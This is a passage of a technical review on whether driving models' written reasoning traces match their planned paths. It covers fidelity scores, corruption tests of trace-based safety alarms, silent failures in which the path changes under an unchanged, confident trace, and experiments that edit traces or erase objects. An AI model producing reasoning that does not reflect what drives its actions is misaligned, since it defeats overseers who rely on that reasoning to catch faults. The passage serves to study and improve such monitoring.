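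Paths that came with low-fidelity traces were worse, with an average error of 2.28 metres against the human driver's path, compared with 1.69 metres for paths whose traces scored at least 50%. Mayumu and colleagues call fidelity a predictive safety signal for this reason. But a busy junction has more objects that can be left out of a short trace and is also harder to drive through, so scene difficulty could produce the same difference. Comparing scenes of similar difficulty would help separate the two explanations.

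Their formal definition also has a problem. It requires a perfectly faithful model's trace to provide no information about the path beyond what the scene provides. A common-cause planner meets this condition, but a planner that samples a sentence and then follows it does not, because knowing the sentence helps predict the path.

### Traces that change when the image degrades

A trace might still be a useful warning if it changes when the cameras fail. Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of their area, then compared the outputs with those from the original images. In 221 of 265 valid runs (83.4%), both the trace and the path changed, and they classed these as faithful. In 38 (14.3%), only the path changed. They call these silent failures because monitoring the trace would not reveal them.

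It is hard to know how much of this the blur caused. Without any blur, a new random seed changed the trace in 88 of the 100 clips. The path varies with the seed too, and the paper does not report how large a difference counted as a change. A common cause could also have changed both the trace and the path.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both at NVIDIA, ran a much larger and better controlled test in *Lost in Fog*. They took 1,996 recorded scenes and applied eight corruptions to the images from all the cameras: four strengths of random pixel noise, darkening, brightening, and two densities of artificial fog. For each of the 15,968 comparisons, they reset the random seed and checked whether the corrupted images gave exactly the same trace, word for word, as the clean ones.

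The trace changed in 5,443 comparisons, and in these the path moved by an average of 21.8 metres on the paper's measure, compared with 4.1 metres when the trace stayed the same. The paper then treated any change in the trace as an alarm and any path movement of more than 5 metres as an unsafe event.

| Corruption | Trace changed | Path moved over 5 m | Rise in ADE | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate | AUC |
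|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, strength 10 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 0.01 m | 81.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.873 |
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 0.06 m | 81.9% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 0.864 |
| Bright | 31.9% | 34.7% | 0.06 m | 79.1% | 72.8% | 10.2% | 0.813 |
| Dark | 39.0% | 51.7% | 0.05 m | 84.2% | 63.5% | 12.8% | 0.754 |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 0.09 m | 84.1% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 0.749 |
| Noise, strength 30 | 35.0% | 48.5% | 0.07 m | 83.4% | 60.1% | 11.3% | 0.744 |
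| Noise, strength 50 | 45.4% | 61.0% | 0.15 m | 83.8% | 62.4% | 18.9% | 0.717 |
| Noise, strength 70 | 52.7% | 70.6% | 0.30 m | 84.9% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.681 |
| All | 34.1% | 43.8% | 0.10 m | 83.2% | 64.7% | 10.2% | 0.773 |

Precision is the share of alarms that came with an unsafe event, and recall is the share of unsafe events that set off an alarm. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe event shows a larger change in wording than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overall, the alarm caught about two thirds of the unsafe events. Under the heaviest noise, 70.6% of the paths crossed the threshold for an unsafe event, so an alarm that fired at random would have had a precision of 70.6% there, and the alarm's apparently steady precision has to be judged against that figure.

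### How far the paths really moved

A path that moves 21.8 metres sounds catastrophic, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe even 5 metres as enough to carry a car across several lanes at motorway speed. Their measure, however, combines the gaps at all 64 waypoints:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{64} d_i^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the clean and corrupted paths at waypoint $i$. If the gap is the same everywhere, $D$ is eight times that gap.

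The reported errors confirm that $D$ cannot be an average distance. The clean paths were on average 2.0 metres from the human driver's path and the corrupted ones 2.1 metres, so the clean and corrupted paths could be at most 4.1 metres apart on average. The mean of $D$ over all the comparisons was about 10.2 metres.

The 5-metre threshold therefore corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.6 metres per waypoint, and 21.8 metres corresponds to about 2.7 metres per waypoint. If the gap grows steadily from zero, a path at the threshold ends about 1.1 metres from the clean one. Like ADE, the measure does not distinguish sideways gaps from gaps along the lane.

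Many of the "unsafe events" are thus modest differences between two paths, either of which may be acceptable. Consistent with this, average error rose by only 0.3 metres under the heaviest noise, and by up to 0.36 metres in scenes with a stop signal and up to 0.34 metres in scenes with a vehicle to follow. The test was also open-loop, so there were no collisions or road departures to count. The alarm detects a changed path, but the study does not establish how often the new path was dangerous.

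In the dark, 39% of the traces changed and 51.7% of the paths moved past the threshold, while the average error rose by only 0.05 metres. The paths therefore changed without ending up much further, on average, from what the human driver did. Priyadershi and Frtunikj compare the changed traces with the small rise in error and suggest that a problem can show up in the trace before it shows up in the path, but a larger share of paths than of traces had changed.

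### A possible fault in the random numbers

Sampling could explain some of the link between changed traces and changed paths. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, found two sources of randomness in the model's released code. The model picks each word of the trace partly at random, and the action expert starts from a random sequence of actions.

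If the model samples the trace and then the path with the same random number generator, a longer trace uses up more random numbers before path sampling begins. The action expert then starts from different noise, so the path can change even if neither the new words nor the corrupted image affected it. If the trace doesn't change, neither does the starting noise, which would keep the two paths close together.

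Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before every run and conclude that sampling variation does not affect their count of changed traces. Resetting the seed makes each run repeatable, but it does not guarantee that the path will start from the same noise after two traces of different lengths. NVIDIA's sample code for the later Alpamayo 2 Super sets one seed for both trace and path, but that does not show how the R1 test worked.

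Jeon and colleagues changed Alpamayo 1 so that several sampled paths shared one trace, and the spread of the paths hardly shrank. Different starting noise alone was enough to produce most of the usual variety.

The table is compatible with this explanation, but also with two others. Under the mildest noise, 18.1% of traces changed and 18.8% of paths crossed the threshold, but the average error barely moved. We would expect this result if a changed trace often just led to a different and equally good sample, if the text influenced the path, or if these scenes were close calls between two reasonable manoeuvres. Supplying the same starting noise to both runs would separate the first explanation from the other two. A second set of clean runs with new seeds would show how far paths move without image degradation.

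Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link between stable traces and stable paths as "correlational rather than causal", since both may depend on the same visual features. They report a correlation of 0.53 across individual comparisons and 0.99 across the eight corruptions. The 0.99 figure doesn't establish that text and path are connected, because stronger corruption would disturb both even if they weren't.

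In a further test, they cut the trace off after one token, and the average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. The increase was largest in lane changes, at 0.91 metres. This suggests that generating a trace helps the model. But as they acknowledge, the cut also changes how many tokens the model generates, so the test does not isolate the effect of reasoning. It also does not show whether the path follows the trace.

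### Confident text in heavy noise

The worst result for a monitor came under the heaviest noise, where the alarm missed 36.7% of the paths that crossed the threshold. In these cases, about 517 of the 1,996 scenes, the trace was identical to the one from clean images although the path had moved. Across all scenes with unchanged traces, the path deviated by an average of 8.6 metres, or about 1.1 metres per waypoint.

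When the text did change, it stayed fluent. In one example, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" was replaced by a statement that the car should keep its lane because no critical agent needed attention. Nothing in the new sentence indicates that the cameras were failing or that the model had lost track of a vehicle. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the model's statements that the lane ahead is clear were essentially as confident for corrupted images as for clean ones. They suggest that the language part falls back on common phrases when the images become hard to read, while the path generator has no such fallback and fails. Average error rose only modestly, so "fails" is probably too strong for most scenes, but a monitor still could not identify the bad scenes from the wording.

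Their statement about confidence refers only to the wording of the traces. They do not report the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, which might reveal doubt that the sentences omit. They recommend training models to hedge when the input is poor. The format of Alpamayo's training traces gives the model few examples of stating that it cannot see. Until that changes, a confident trace is not evidence that the cameras are working, and a separate check of image quality would be more informative.

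### Monitoring without a clean copy

All of these alarm figures depend on a clean version of the corrupted image, which a car driving into fog does not have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj do not claim that their alarm could run on the road. They propose two substitutes but leave them to future work, and there appear to be no published tests of either on driving traces.

A monitor could compare each trace with the one before it and raise an alarm if the meaning changes abruptly while the scene does not. It would need another way to tell whether the scene had changed, because a trace should change when a light turns green. It would also have to tolerate ordinary variation between runs. Mayumu and colleagues saw the trace change in 88 clips, which implies that two runs on the same clean images differed at least 59% of the time. That is more often than the heaviest noise changed a trace when the seed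 was fixed. The two studies used different clips, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that exact matching would cause frequent false alarms unless the car used the same seed at every step.

Matching by meaning is more forgiving, and may be too forgiving. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used a standard sentence-similarity program, which gave a score above 0.85 out of 1 to a sentence about keeping a distance from the lead vehicle and another about keeping the lane because the road is clear. Comparing consecutive traces can also miss gradual or lasting faults. If a dirty lens hides the lead vehicle for a minute, the model may repeat "keep lane, the road is clear" at every step, and the traces will agree perfectly.

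Even at the 4.1% false-alarm rate measured under mild noise, a monitor that checked once a second would also raise about 150 false alarms in an hour of otherwise normal driving. It would need several alarms in a row, or confirmation from another sensor, before stopping the car.

The other proposal is a small classifier that takes the trace's token embeddings, the vectors that represent its words, and predicts whether the path has deviated. It would train on the paired clean and corrupted runs, and the car would no longer need a clean image. If the vectors represent only the words, the classifier must give the same answer whenever clean and corrupted images produce the same sentence, so it could not distinguish those 517 heavy-noise cases from their clean counterparts. Vectors from deeper in the network might reveal the difference, but the monitor would then depend on the model's internal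 state, and the readable sentence would add little. Training on the existing labels would also teach the classifier to predict the flawed 5-metre threshold rather than danger.

Research on robot arms has gone further in this direction. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a small network that tracks a robot model's internal states over time and predicts whether the task will fail and how. When the failure score crosses a calibrated threshold, the system pauses the robot, applies a correction for the predicted type of failure, and lets it continue. For example, it moves the gripper sideways after a bad grasp. A car at motorway speed cannot pause like this, so a driving version would have to warn early enough for a safe fallback.

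## Comparing a short verbal decision with a detailed path

A trace names one of a few manoeuvres, while an Alpamayo path has 64 waypoints. A program has to reduce the waypoints to a manoeuvre before the two can be compared, so every agreement rate depends on that reduction, and the program's thresholds can determine the result.

*Alpamayo-R1* lists the decisions that NVIDIA's annotators chose from when they labelled the training traces. They picked at most one from each column of the list.

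| Longitudinal (speed) | Lateral (steering) |
|---|---|
| Track a set speed | Keep to the lane |
| Follow a lead vehicle | Merge or split |
| Adapt speed to the road, such as a bend or bump | Nudge within the lane |
| Search for a gap | Nudge out of the lane and return |
| Accelerate to pass | Change lane |
| Yield to another road user | Pull over |
| Stop at a fixed point, such as a red light | Turn |
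| | Abort a manoeuvre |

Nudges, lane changes and turns also specify left or right. With "none" as an option in each column, the list allows 104 combinations.

Many paths fit each combination of labels. The same braking can also count as following, adapting, gap-searching, yielding or stopping, depending on the reason for it, which the path doesn't contain. Annotators also labelled only the first action after the chosen moment. If a car slows for a speed bump and changes lane four seconds later, the trace may describe only the slowing for the bump, although the path covers both actions.

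### What "slow down" leaves open

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h), 40 metres behind a stationary queue, and the trace is "Slow down because traffic ahead has stopped". A car that brakes at a steady rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 3 metres per second squared, it stops after 24 metres, with 16 metres to spare. At 1 metre per second squared, it would need 72 metres, so it hits the queue after four seconds, still moving at 8 metres per second.

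The car must brake at 1.8 metres per second squared or more to stop in time. "Slow down" also describes every path with gentler braking, and all of those end in a collision. The two planned paths above end 32 metres apart after 6.4 seconds, yet both match the stated manoeuvre. A planner could therefore have perfect trace-trajectory consistency and still drive into the queue.

NVIDIA's finer meta-actions, "gentle decelerate" and "strong decelerate", could separate these two paths, but the traces use the coarser decisions.

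### From a path to a label

Nguyen and colleagues point out that NVIDIA has not published its method for measuring agreement between reasoning and action. Their own rules, in an appendix to *VLADriveBench*, cover speed but not steering. They applied them in CARLA, a driving simulator, as follows:

1. Three AI models classify the trace by majority vote as maintaining speed, accelerating, decelerating or keeping a distance.
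2. A rule converts this class into one or two acceptable actions, depending on the car's current speed.
3. Another rule compares the current speed with the target speed that the car's controller derives from the waypoints. A change of more than 10% counts as "accelerate" or "decelerate". A smaller change counts as "maintain" and also as whichever of the other two matches its direction.
4. The trace and the path agree if they have at least one action in common.

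At 1 metre per second or less, a fixed threshold of 0.1 metres per second replaces the 10%, because percentages exaggerate noise at such low speeds. The second step works like this:

| Trace | Below 5 m/s | At 5 m/s or more |
|---|---|---|
| "Maintain speed" | Accelerate | Maintain or accelerate |
| "Speed up" | Accelerate | Accelerate or maintain |
| "Slow down" | Decelerate (or maintain, at 1 m/s or less) | Decelerate |

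"Maintain speed" can mean accelerating because the models also write it when the car has barely started to move and needs to build up speed. This reading is sensible but has odd effects near the thresholds. If a model writes "maintain speed" when the car is moving at 3 metres per second, a target of 5 metres per second passes and a target of 2.97 fails. If it writes "speed up" at 6 metres per second, a target of 5.5 passes, because an 8% drop still counts as maintaining speed.

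The meaning of "keep a safe distance" depends on the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. If this is above two seconds, the program converts the phrase to maintaining speed, and otherwise to slowing down. Nguyen and colleagues relate this to the two-second rule that drivers learn, but that rule divides the gap by the car's own speed. If two cars are 4 metres apart and both moving at 8 metres per second, the time gap is half a second but the time to collision is infinite, so the program would treat the gap as safe.

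These details affect the published results. At 2 to 4 metres per second, Alpamayo-R1's paths counted mainly as "maintain" in all 1,357 cases where the trace called for acceleration and all 1,060 where it called for slowing down, so agreement depended only on whether a speed change of less than 10% went up or down. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the same pattern in all but one case. ORION's paths sped up in 95% of the cases that called for acceleration and slowed down in 81% of those that called for slowing down.

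The controllers may account for part of this difference. The appendix doesn't specify how far ahead the target speed is. If it is one control step (0.1 seconds) ahead, a 10% drop from 3 metres per second requires braking at 3 metres per second squared, so ordinary braking would count as maintaining speed. ORION's target speed comes from a different type of controller.

Agreement also fell as Alpamayo 1.5 approached a stopped car in its lane, from 96% at more than 20 metres to 13% between 10 and 20 metres. This is probably because the models tend to write "slow down" when the car they are driving has almost stopped. The rules allow for this only at 1 metre per second or less, so they count "slow down" as a disagreement if the car is moving at a steady 1.5 metres per second.

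Other developers draw the lines elsewhere. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindDrive*, a planner from several of ORION's developers, label a path "slow down" only if the speed falls by more than 40%, and "slow down rapidly" only if it falls by more than 80%. (The printed formula compares a negative number with a positive threshold, so it presumably refers to the size of the drop.) Applying both sets of rules to the queue example gives:

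| | Braking at 1 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Hits the queue at 8 m/s | Stops 16 m short |
| Nguyen and colleagues, target one second ahead | Maintain or decelerate | Decelerate |
| Fu and colleagues, speed after three seconds | Maintain fast speed | Slow down |

The path that causes the collision agrees with "slow down" under the first set of rules and contradicts it under the second.

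Steering labels can come from curvature, which Alpamayo outputs directly. Curvature multiplied by speed gives the rate at which the car's heading changes. At 10 metres per second, a curvature of 0.02 per metre turns the car by about 11 degrees per second, or 73 degrees over the whole path. A program could label each step "steer left" or "steer right" and then add up the changes in heading. A large total suggests a turn, while a swing to the left followed by an equal swing to the right suggests a lane change. But a car following a long bend can produce the same numbers as a car turning at a junction, so the program also needs to know where the road goes.

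### The direction test

Manalu and colleagues used a simpler rule for steering. A language model classified each trace as left, right or straight, and they kept the scenes classified as left or right. They checked whether the path's last waypoint lay on that side of the car's starting position. They used NVIDIA's public driving data and DriveLM, a set of recorded scenes with questions and answers.

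| Model | Data | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA | NVIDIA | 66 of 74 (89%) | Not reported |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | NVIDIA | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |

In both Alpamayo models, the stated direction matches the side the path reaches about as often as a coin toss would. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated direction provides almost no information about which side the path reaches. That is true of the endpoints, but the car may still have followed the stated manoeuvre, because on a bending road the endpoint mostly shows where the road goes.

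Suppose the trace is "Nudge left to pass the parked van", and the car moves half a metre to the left within its lane. The road curves gently to the right with a radius of 1 kilometre. Over a distance $s$, a bend of radius $R$ moves the road sideways by about

$$\frac{s^2}{2R}$$

At 10 metres per second the car covers 64 metres, and over that distance the road curves about 2 metres to the right. The path therefore ends 1.5 metres to the right even if the car is still holding its half-metre nudge to the left, and the test counts a contradiction. Any right-hand bend with a radius below about 4 kilometres would hide this nudge, and few drivers would notice a bend that slight. The same error would occur on a straight road if the car started out pointing half a degree to the right of its lane.

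NVIDIA also defines nudges as temporary. If the car has returned to the middle of its lane by the end of the path, whether the endpoint falls to the left or right is close to random, even on a perfectly straight road.

How far this explains the result depends on the share of nudges, which Manalu and colleagues do not report. Suppose every turn or lane change ends on the stated side and nudges end on either side at random. If $f$ is the share of turns and lane changes, the expected agreement is

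$$f+\frac{1-f}{2}$$

Allowing for chance, $f$ could be at most about 7% to be compatible with Alpamayo 1.5's 46%, and at most about 15% for Alpamayo-R1's result. The endpoint rule could therefore explain the whole result only if nearly all the stated movements were nudges, although a bend with a radius below about 600 metres can also hide a lane change.

Many of them probably were nudges. On the same NVIDIA recordings, Alpamayo 1.5's traces included a direction in 155 scenes and AutoVLA's in only 74, which suggests that Alpamayo's traces mention small movements that AutoVLA's omit. The examples that Manalu and colleagues print for Alpamayo 1.5 are nudges, while AutoVLA's 7-metre gap is typical of larger manoeuvres. AutoVLA is also given a driving instruction, which could determine both the stated direction and the path. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that its text and path are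 more closely connected.

One example does point to a real mismatch. When Manalu and colleagues removed an object from the images, Alpamayo 1.5's trace changed from a rightward nudge to a leftward one, but the path stayed almost the same. The road was the same in both runs, so a bend can't explain the mismatch. The endpoint rule may well explain most of the coin-toss result, but this case suggests it doesn't explain all of it.

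A better test would measure the car's distance from the centre of its lane at every waypoint, subtract its distance at the start, and take the side of the largest deviation. In the example above, this gives half a metre to the left, as stated. Deviations below about 20 centimetres could count as no movement. The test should also report nudges, lane changes and turns separately, and score turns by the road the car takes. It requires lane positions, from a map or from the images. A runtime monitor discussed later also uses lane-relative evidence.

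### Planners that give the label a job

Three designs from December 2025 give the verbal decision a larger part in planning. MindDrive does this most directly, using one language model with two small sets of added weights. With the first set, the model picks one of seven speed labels, such as "stop", and one of six path labels, such as "lane follow". With the second, it turns the two labels and the images into six waypoints for speed over three seconds and 20 points along the route.

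Fu and colleagues first used recorded driving to train both the choice of labels and their conversion to paths. They then fixed the conversion and used reinforcement learning in CARLA to improve only the choice of labels. The model received +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision, a red-light violation, leaving the route or ignoring a stop sign. The smaller version's success rate rose from 49.3% to 55.1%, and from 54.7% to 59.4% on routes outside this training. Because the training changed only the choice of labels, the improvement must have come through them, which is better evidence that the labels affect the driving than a high agreement rate would be.

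However, Fu and colleagues do not report how often the finished model's paths perform the stated manoeuvres. They call the mapping one-to-one because they checked that the labels in the training data matched the recorded paths, which does not test the model's output. The labels are also broad. "Maintain slow speed" covers any speed from 0.05 to 5 metres per second, assuming the paper, which gives no units, uses metres per second. MindDrive can also describe the scene and give reasons, but the reward doesn't depend on that text, so the evidence for the labels does not extend to the explanations.

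*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding et al., 2025) adds times to the labels. The model divides the next 6.4 seconds into intervals, with separate labels for speed, turning and lane. For example, it may plan to keep its speed until 0.9 seconds and then accelerate, while changing lanes to the left until 4.4 seconds. It can then write a short critique of this plan and revise the labels before generating the path.

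The times would distinguish the two braking paths in the queue example. The safe path would be "decelerate" until 4.0 seconds and then "wait", while the unsafe one would be "decelerate" throughout. From the first description and the car's speed, a monitor could calculate that the car stops after about 24 metres. The second description would only narrow the distance travelled to between 38 and 77 metres. The vocabulary has no label for nudges, so a car that moves over for a cyclist without leaving its lane would have the same lane label as one that doesn't move over.

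Peng and colleagues report an overlap of 0.915 between the model's first labels and the correct ones, and 0.921 after revision. These scores compare the labels with the human driver's path rather than the path the model plans, so they do not measure whether the model's reasoning trace is consistent with its trajectory. A high overlap is also easy to reach because most driving consists of going straight in one lane.

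A test on the version without self-critique gives better evidence. When Peng and colleagues replaced its labels with the correct ones, the error of the best of six paths fell from 0.84 to 0.48 metres, so the labels clearly influence the path. The average error across all six paths was still 1.00 metre, which roughly shows how much even correct, timed labels leave undetermined. The test doesn't show whether the path would also follow a wrong label. In another test, they forced the model with self-critique to revise every plan. The labels got worse, with an overlap of 0.857, and the error rose from 0.77 to 0.93 metres. The worse labels may have caused the larger error, but the extra text could also have disturbed the planning in other ways.

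In *dVLM-AD*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) generate the text and the path together. Their model starts from a template with blanks for objects, an explanation, a manoeuvre and waypoints, and fills them in over several rounds. Each blank can depend on every other, so the text and the path can influence each other. To measure consistency, they use rules to convert the path to a manoeuvre and compare it with the stated one, giving less credit for trivial cases such as "keep speed".

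| Data | Agreement | dVLM-AD | Left-to-right model |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (city driving) | Speed | 87.1% | 85.3% |
| | Steering | 88.5% | 85.7% |
| Waymo (rare situations) | Speed | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| | Steering | 85.7% | 85.9% |

The left-to-right model was trained on the same data but from a different base model, so the order of generation may not explain the whole difference. The clearest gain in agreement is for speed on the Waymo data. In one printed example, both models wrote "slow down", but the left-to-right model's path sped up from about 2.5 to 9.4 metres per second. dVLM-AD's path agreed better, though it came to a complete stop within a second rather than just slowing down.

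When a model generates the text and the path together, agreement between them is harder to interpret. If a faulty path influences the text so that the two match, a monitor that checks for contradictions will miss the fault. The monitor could still detect that the stated manoeuvre was wrong for the scene, such as "speed up" at a red light, but it would need its own information about the light.

The template can also distort the text. When it reserved five blanks for the steering label, many labels reflected the number of blanks rather than a driving decision. 43% of them were "right lane change", the longest phrase available, and average agreement was only 36%. Letting the model delete unused blanks raised agreement to 80%.

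### How detailed the text should be

A model can generate a label like "stop" quickly, and a monitor can check it in microseconds. The part of MindDrive that chooses the label takes about 50 of the planner's 540 milliseconds. More detailed text takes longer to generate. In *Counterfactual VLA*'s tests, a path alone took 10 tokens, timed labels with a path took about 85, and adding a language explanation brought the total to 144. Forcing the model to critique and revise every plan raised the total to 257.

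More detail also gives a monitor more chances to be wrong. If a program wrongly rejects 2% of correct claims, a trace with ten independent correct claims triggers a false alarm 18% of the time. Each claim needs its own threshold, and even one is hard to set, as the disputes over "maintain speed" and "nudge left" show.

Timed labels narrow the range of possible paths without requiring a monitor to interpret long explanations, but the monitor can already calculate how hard the car will brake from the planned waypoints. In the queue example, the waypoints show that the car plans to travel 56 metres when only 40 are free. The trace can add the reason for braking, but comparing manoeuvre labels does not test that reason.

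## Experiments that edit the trace or the scene

Several groups have edited the reasoning traces or input images of driving VLAs and regenerated the paths to see what changes. The results differ between models and, for Alpamayo 1.5, between studies of the same weights.

### The decoupling hypothesis

Song and colleagues proposed in 2025 that reasoning and planning are decoupled, meaning that training teaches a driving model to write plausible reasoning that does not determine its path. They built about 50,000 training samples from nuPlan's driving logs. For each sample, they gave GPT-4.1 labels for the objects and traffic lights, along with the path the human driver went on to take, so even the reference reasoning it wrote was an explanation of a path that already existed.

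Their main evidence comes from the training ablations described earlier. Versions without reasoning, or with neither reasoning nor images, drove about as well as the full model, but leaving out the text inputs for speed, past motion and navigation goal lowered the three-second open-loop score from 92.56 to 54.56.

Manalu and colleagues object that ablations of this kind test whether learning to reason improves driving, but not whether a trained model uses its text. Song and colleagues also report a more direct test, in which they replaced the driving decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scenario and let the model go on to plan its path. The model scored 92.39, almost the same as before. It would have scored much lower if it had followed the substituted decisions, so it was probably ignoring them.

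However, the model was ignoring the images too. Replacing them with a contradictory scene gave a score of 92.36. The model was mostly extrapolating its past motion. Adding a false sideways speed of a tenth of the car's forward speed moved the end of the path by 5.9 metres on average, more than twice as far as that speed alone would carry the car. The evidence for decoupling is therefore strongest for models that receive their motion as text, on drives where extrapolation works well.

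Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, found in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* that the reasoning trace strongly influenced decisions in other models. When they replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect trace and kept the images the same, the F1 score for navigation decisions, which combines precision and recall, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. This result is not directly comparable with that of Song and colleagues, who scored whole paths rather than discrete decisions.

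### Five edits to a model's own trace

Manalu and colleagues tested four downloadable models on 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 driving events recorded by NVIDIA. They edited each model's own text in five ways:

- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- **Swap:** insert the decision sentence from another scene.
- **Mistake:** have a language model rewrite the decision, so that "nudge left" past a truck on the right becomes "nudge right" past a truck on the left.
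- **Negate:** use a template to reverse the decision, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes carrying on because the path is clear.

Any change of wording can change a neural network's output, even if the meaning stays the same, so for each scene the researchers also tested a paraphrase and subtracted its effect. For scale, they blanked the cameras, which moved the paths by an average of 2.4 to 3.3 metres, depending on the model and data. The table gives each edit's remaining effect as a share of that movement.

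| Model | Data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA | NVIDIA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION | DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | NVIDIA | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, all three changes of meaning (the swap, the negation and the rewritten decision) moved the path more than filler did. Alpamayo-R1 is harder to interpret because only the rewritten decision had a sizeable effect. If the model followed the meaning of its trace, the swap and the negation should have moved its path too.

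Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's trace moved the path by only 5 millimetres more than paraphrasing it did. In these scenes, the model's own trace seems to add almost nothing to what the path generator gets from the images. A wrong trace still moves the path, so deleting the text alone would not have revealed its influence.

The largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5, 19%, corresponds to an average movement of 0.64 metres. To get a sense of its size, suppose that the edit changes only how hard the car brakes. With a constant change in acceleration $a$ over $T$ seconds, the mean gap between the two paths is

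$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \tfrac{1}{2}at^2\,dt=\frac{aT^2}{6}$$

A mean gap of 0.64 metres over 6.4 seconds implies a change in acceleration of about 0.09 metres per second squared, which a passenger would hardly notice. Carrying on instead of stopping would normally require a change at least ten times as large.

The average may hide stronger responses, though. Many of Alpamayo 1.5's traces on these recordings mention sideways movements, and fully reversing a small nudge moves the path by only about a metre. A few large responses mixed with many tiny ones would also give this average. Because ADE doesn't measure direction, the result shows that the meaning of the text affects the path, but not that the path follows the new text.

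### Erasing an object from the images

Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images. They took an object that the model's trace gave as a reason for its action, erased it from every frame, and had the model generate a new trace and path. The editing program, ObjectClear, also removes the object's shadows and reflections. The researchers discarded scenes where signs of the object remained, such as the glow of an erased vehicle's tail lights. They erased 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

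When the researchers inspected the new traces, they found that the traces no longer cited the missing object as present or relevant. This is good evidence that these traces respond to the images. However, the path did not always match the manoeuvre stated in the new trace. For example, Alpamayo 1.5's stated nudge changed sides, but its path stayed almost the same. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

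Even if the trace and the path had always changed together, the edited images could have caused each change separately. The experiment also lacks a comparison with objects that the trace did not mention. If erasing an irrelevant parked car changed the trace and the path just as often, the effect would not be specific to the objects the trace named.

In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) made a similar comparison using accident videos. They fine-tuned general vision-language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed, then masked either an object causally relevant to the accident or one that was not. The models changed their decisions about equally often in both cases, whereas people changed theirs selectively, when the relevant object was masked. Masking is cruder than ObjectClear's realistic erasure, so some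 of the changes may be reactions to the mask itself.

In the same study, training a model to write about what would have prevented the accident made it more cautious but no better at telling when caution was needed. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the share of correct "stop" decisions rose from 21.7% to 45.7%, but that of correct "keep speed" decisions fell from 59.3% to 45.1%. Text can thus influence decisions by shifting a model's general tendency, even if the reason it gives has little to do with the choice.

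### ORION reacts to text but not to its meaning

Nguyen and colleagues, at Uber, replaced the models' text while the models drove in the CARLA simulator. As a control, they inserted each model's own text through the same procedure. The control did not change Alpamayo's paths at all and changed ORION's by less than 2 millimetres.

ORION answers three questions before planning: what the scene looks like, which objects matter, and what the car should do. The researchers wrote answers containing a hazard report and an instruction to stop. They also took text that ORION had generated at a step where it braked and inserted it throughout another drive. The table gives the average change in how far ahead the planned path reached after three seconds on an empty city road.

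| Inserted text | Change in distance |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane, stop | +0.19 m |
| Animal in the lane, stop | +0.21 m |
| Red light, stop | +0.22 m |
| ORION's own text from a braking step | −0.43 m |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 m |
| "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| "depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m |

The orders to stop made ORION plan slightly longer paths. When the researchers let the car follow them, its average speed rose from 6.5 to about 8.2 metres per second. The text that made it brake was advice to keep its speed because the road was clear. The meaning of that text can't have caused the braking, since the same words in random order worked equally well and a single repeated word worked better.

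The effect depended heavily on the number of words. Three repetitions of "depicts" lengthened the path by 0.23 metres, while longer strings mostly shortened it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION has learned arbitrary associations between text patterns and paths. Unfamiliar images probably don't explain the result, because ORION's training data came from CARLA. The edits by Manalu and colleagues, on recordings of real streets, suggest the same conclusion.

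*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) found similar behaviour in DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model that writes text before it moves. Reversing the stated action in the model's reasoning changed the gripper command in 18.8% of the edited stretches of movement, and gibberish changed it in 22.2%.

### Alpamayo 1.5 brakes and accelerates as told

With Alpamayo, Nguyen and colleagues inserted one sentence in the style of the model's own traces. On the empty city road, "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.35 metres at the two-second mark. The same sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. On a suburban road, the corresponding changes were −0.33, −0.33 and +0.23 metres. Unlike ORION's, these changes were always in the direction that matched the text.

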